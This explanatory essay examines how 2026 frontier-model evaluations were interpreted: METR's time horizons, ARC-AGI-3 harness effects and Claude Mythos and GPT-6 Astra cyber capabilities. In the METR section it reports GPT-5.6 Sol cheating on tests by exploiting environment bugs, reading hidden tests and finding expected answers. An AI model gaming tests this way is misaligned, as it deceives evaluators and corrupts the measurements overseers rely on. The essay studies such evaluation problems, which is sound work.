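People who test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, often have to interpret a surprising score before the model goes on sale, whereas researchers have had five years to look for the cues behind the X-ray predictions. In 2026 the testers faced one score that depended on how they treated cheating, another that depended on the software around the model, and hacking skills that the developer said it had not trained for.

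### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is not the time for which the model itself can run. METR calculates it as follows:

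1. People attempt a set of software tasks, and METR records or estimates how long each one takes them.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the chance of success is 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A few long tasks can move h a great deal. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through these two points gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If a change in scoring raises the 45% to 67%, the horizon jumps to about 290 hours, although no task in the example takes longer than 16.

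Something similar happened when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it found the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended on how METR treated these attempts.

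| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures is right if the question is whether the model does the task as instructed. But it understates the model's ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, and overstates it if METR missed some of the cheating. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that affect the curve most, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years. Counting them as successes treats skill at getting around a test as skill at software engineering.

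METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible when a measurement is unreliable, but the trend is a good guide only if there has been no sudden jump, so it cannot help to detect one. Of the two kinds of evidence, only the other scores could reveal a jump, and METR relied on OpenAI for those. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

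METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. Testers could therefore close the loopholes, state the rules more plainly and rerun the long tasks. If the model then succeeded honestly where it had cheated before, the 11.3-hour estimate was too low because of poor elicitation. If it failed, the estimate was about right.

By November METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say the abilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam,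 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks models can handle in real research are much shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. If he is right, even a robust time horizon would be little evidence of how models perform on work whose success a program cannot check.

### One set of games, two harnesses

A language model keeps nothing between requests except what other software, called a harness, sends back to it. The harness shows the model the current state of a task, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines how much of the history goes into the next request. Two harnesses can therefore give the same model very different memories.

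ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which puzzled its developer because the model had finished commercial video games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting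 it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The model's parameters did not change, so this was a gain in elicitation.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

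| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning this. But the headline gives the harness too much credit, because most of the difference remains when both models use the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. The memory features are also not enough on their own to solve the games, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar ones.

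People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whose ability the 99.9% measures. OpenAI argues that a harness that erases a model's thoughts tests it under conditions it was not trained for and ChatGPT users never encounter. The people who set the human baseline, by contrast, kept their memories. Under Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, the loss of memory is an auxiliary demand if remembering is separate from the ability being tested. ARC Prize thinks remembering is not entirely separate, because the Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve a game and choosing what to write down is part of the challenge. It believes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should succeed under those conditions.

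The Provider Adapter score is more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do, and the Standard score is more useful to someone comparing developers' models. ARC Prize now publishes both. However, the reasoning retained between requests for the higher score is hidden even from ARC Prize, so outsiders cannot examine it.

The top row of the table is also hard to explain. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have little private reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter still added more than 60 points. The cause may be compaction or some other difference in how the harness handles the history, or the setting may not switch off all reasoning. ARC Prize's figures do not distinguish between these possibilities, but testing Astra with each memory feature alone would.

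Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company is describing its own product, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If it is confirmed, a gap between two developers' official scores may partly reflect how well each model works with the official harness. A harness can also do some of the solving itself. Testers could check for this by running a much weaker model in the same harness to see whether it also finishes every game.

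ARC Prize found some evidence of how Astra plays in the model's notes, which record objects, rules and planned moves in Astra's own compact notation. ARC Prize interprets these notes as a symbolic model of each game. Researchers could test this interpretation much as Li's group tested Othello-GPT, by altering a rule in the notes and checking whether Astra's next moves follow it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but does not claim that Astra is an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on this model as the moment AGI arrived.

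### Hacking skills from general training

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They say the skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

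Anthropic's sentence is compatible with training that could have included a great deal of text about security, and even coding exercises that involved it. As with PaLM's Bengali, the claim became stronger when others repeated it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks.

In an experiment with known flaws in a web browser, Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Because a model might remember published solutions, they also had Mythos Preview search for unreported flaws, and it found them in every major operating system and browser. A model may recognise a new flaw because it resembles old ones, which is generalisation rather than recall.

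Outsiders could not check most of these findings at first, because over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic withheld the details. For some of the flaws, it published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a withheld document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed.

Carlini and colleagues explain that the improvements that make a model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. This explanation is incomplete, because a month earlier Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Exploitation may have lagged because an attack needs many steps to go right. A steady improvement in each step can then look like a sudden ability, as in the p^L calculation for long answers.

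Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this explanation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement looks sudden if only complete attacks are counted, but the average number of steps rose by only six. On separate expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

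AISI tested the model independently, but under easy conditions. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Performance was still rising when the model reached AISI's computing limit. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later a newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for such abilities from eight months to 4.7, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even that pace. It was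 unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats writing exploits and finding flaws as separate skills. On an index that combines about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners to search for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The missing control is a run of Opus 4.6 on the same code with the same budget.

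Nobody has shown which part of the training produced the skills. In the blog post *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, uberdavid suggests that reinforcement learning on coding tasks produced them by accident. Training environments have loopholes, and a model that earns rewards by exploiting them may learn to look for weaknesses in any system. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes in METR's tests, but that doesn't show that the habit makes models better at hacking. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, closing the loopholes for one of them, and comparing the copies on cyber tests.

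### Safeguards before the evidence is complete

Developers cannot wait for such experiments before deciding how to handle a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of capability. In cybersecurity, the level above High is Critical. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems or, given only a goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

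On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, monitored its use and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

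OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, replaced the doubt with a finding that Astra was Critical. The model had a perfect score on a public test of exploit writing, but OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. It also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system in tests led by experts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

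The argument for acting on a mere possibility is that a company can lift an unnecessary restriction later, but it cannot undo attacks carried out with a released model. Tests also tend to show only the minimum a model can do, since better prompts or more computing may bring out more. Someone who claims to have discovered a new ability should have to prove it, but that does not mean a dangerous ability should be treated as absent until someone proves it exists. Medical researchers reasoned similarly when they called for testing by group before anyone knew how networks recognised race.

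Later results support the caution about Astra. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, published in December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had been unsure about in August, succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. AISI tested the models without the public versions' guardrails, so ordinary users may not be able to get the same results.

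Critics worry that such announcements reward exaggeration. A company with poor tests can say it "cannot rule out" almost anything, and saying so makes its product sound powerful. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus complained about Mythos Preview that "we were played". He argued that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors and that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions. Epoch AI's analysis partly supports him on finding flaws but contradicts him on exploits. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus passes on a friend's remark that nobody can separate real concern from fear used as marketing, so governments need to be involved.

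Precautions are more credible than a press release because they cost a company something. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including network defence. Outsiders cannot tell how much the delay cost, though, and exclusive access can be a selling point. The costs also give companies an incentive to find that a model falls just short of a threshold, and these decisions can be close. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

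A developer can restrict a model without claiming more than its tests show by saying which result caused the concern, setting a date for a firmer finding and letting an outside body run the decisive test. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a finding, and it addressed the most obvious objection with a new test set, but the evidence it published that day was its own. Outside testing helps only if the tester is free to disagree in public. The terms of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation gave OpenAI the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

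Cyber tests have a clear criterion, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but other thresholds are harder to check. OpenAI's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement, the first model released with the latter rating. Self-improvement depends on the kind of research skills that METR finds increasingly hard to measure, so developers will probably have to make more of these decisions without a reliable score.
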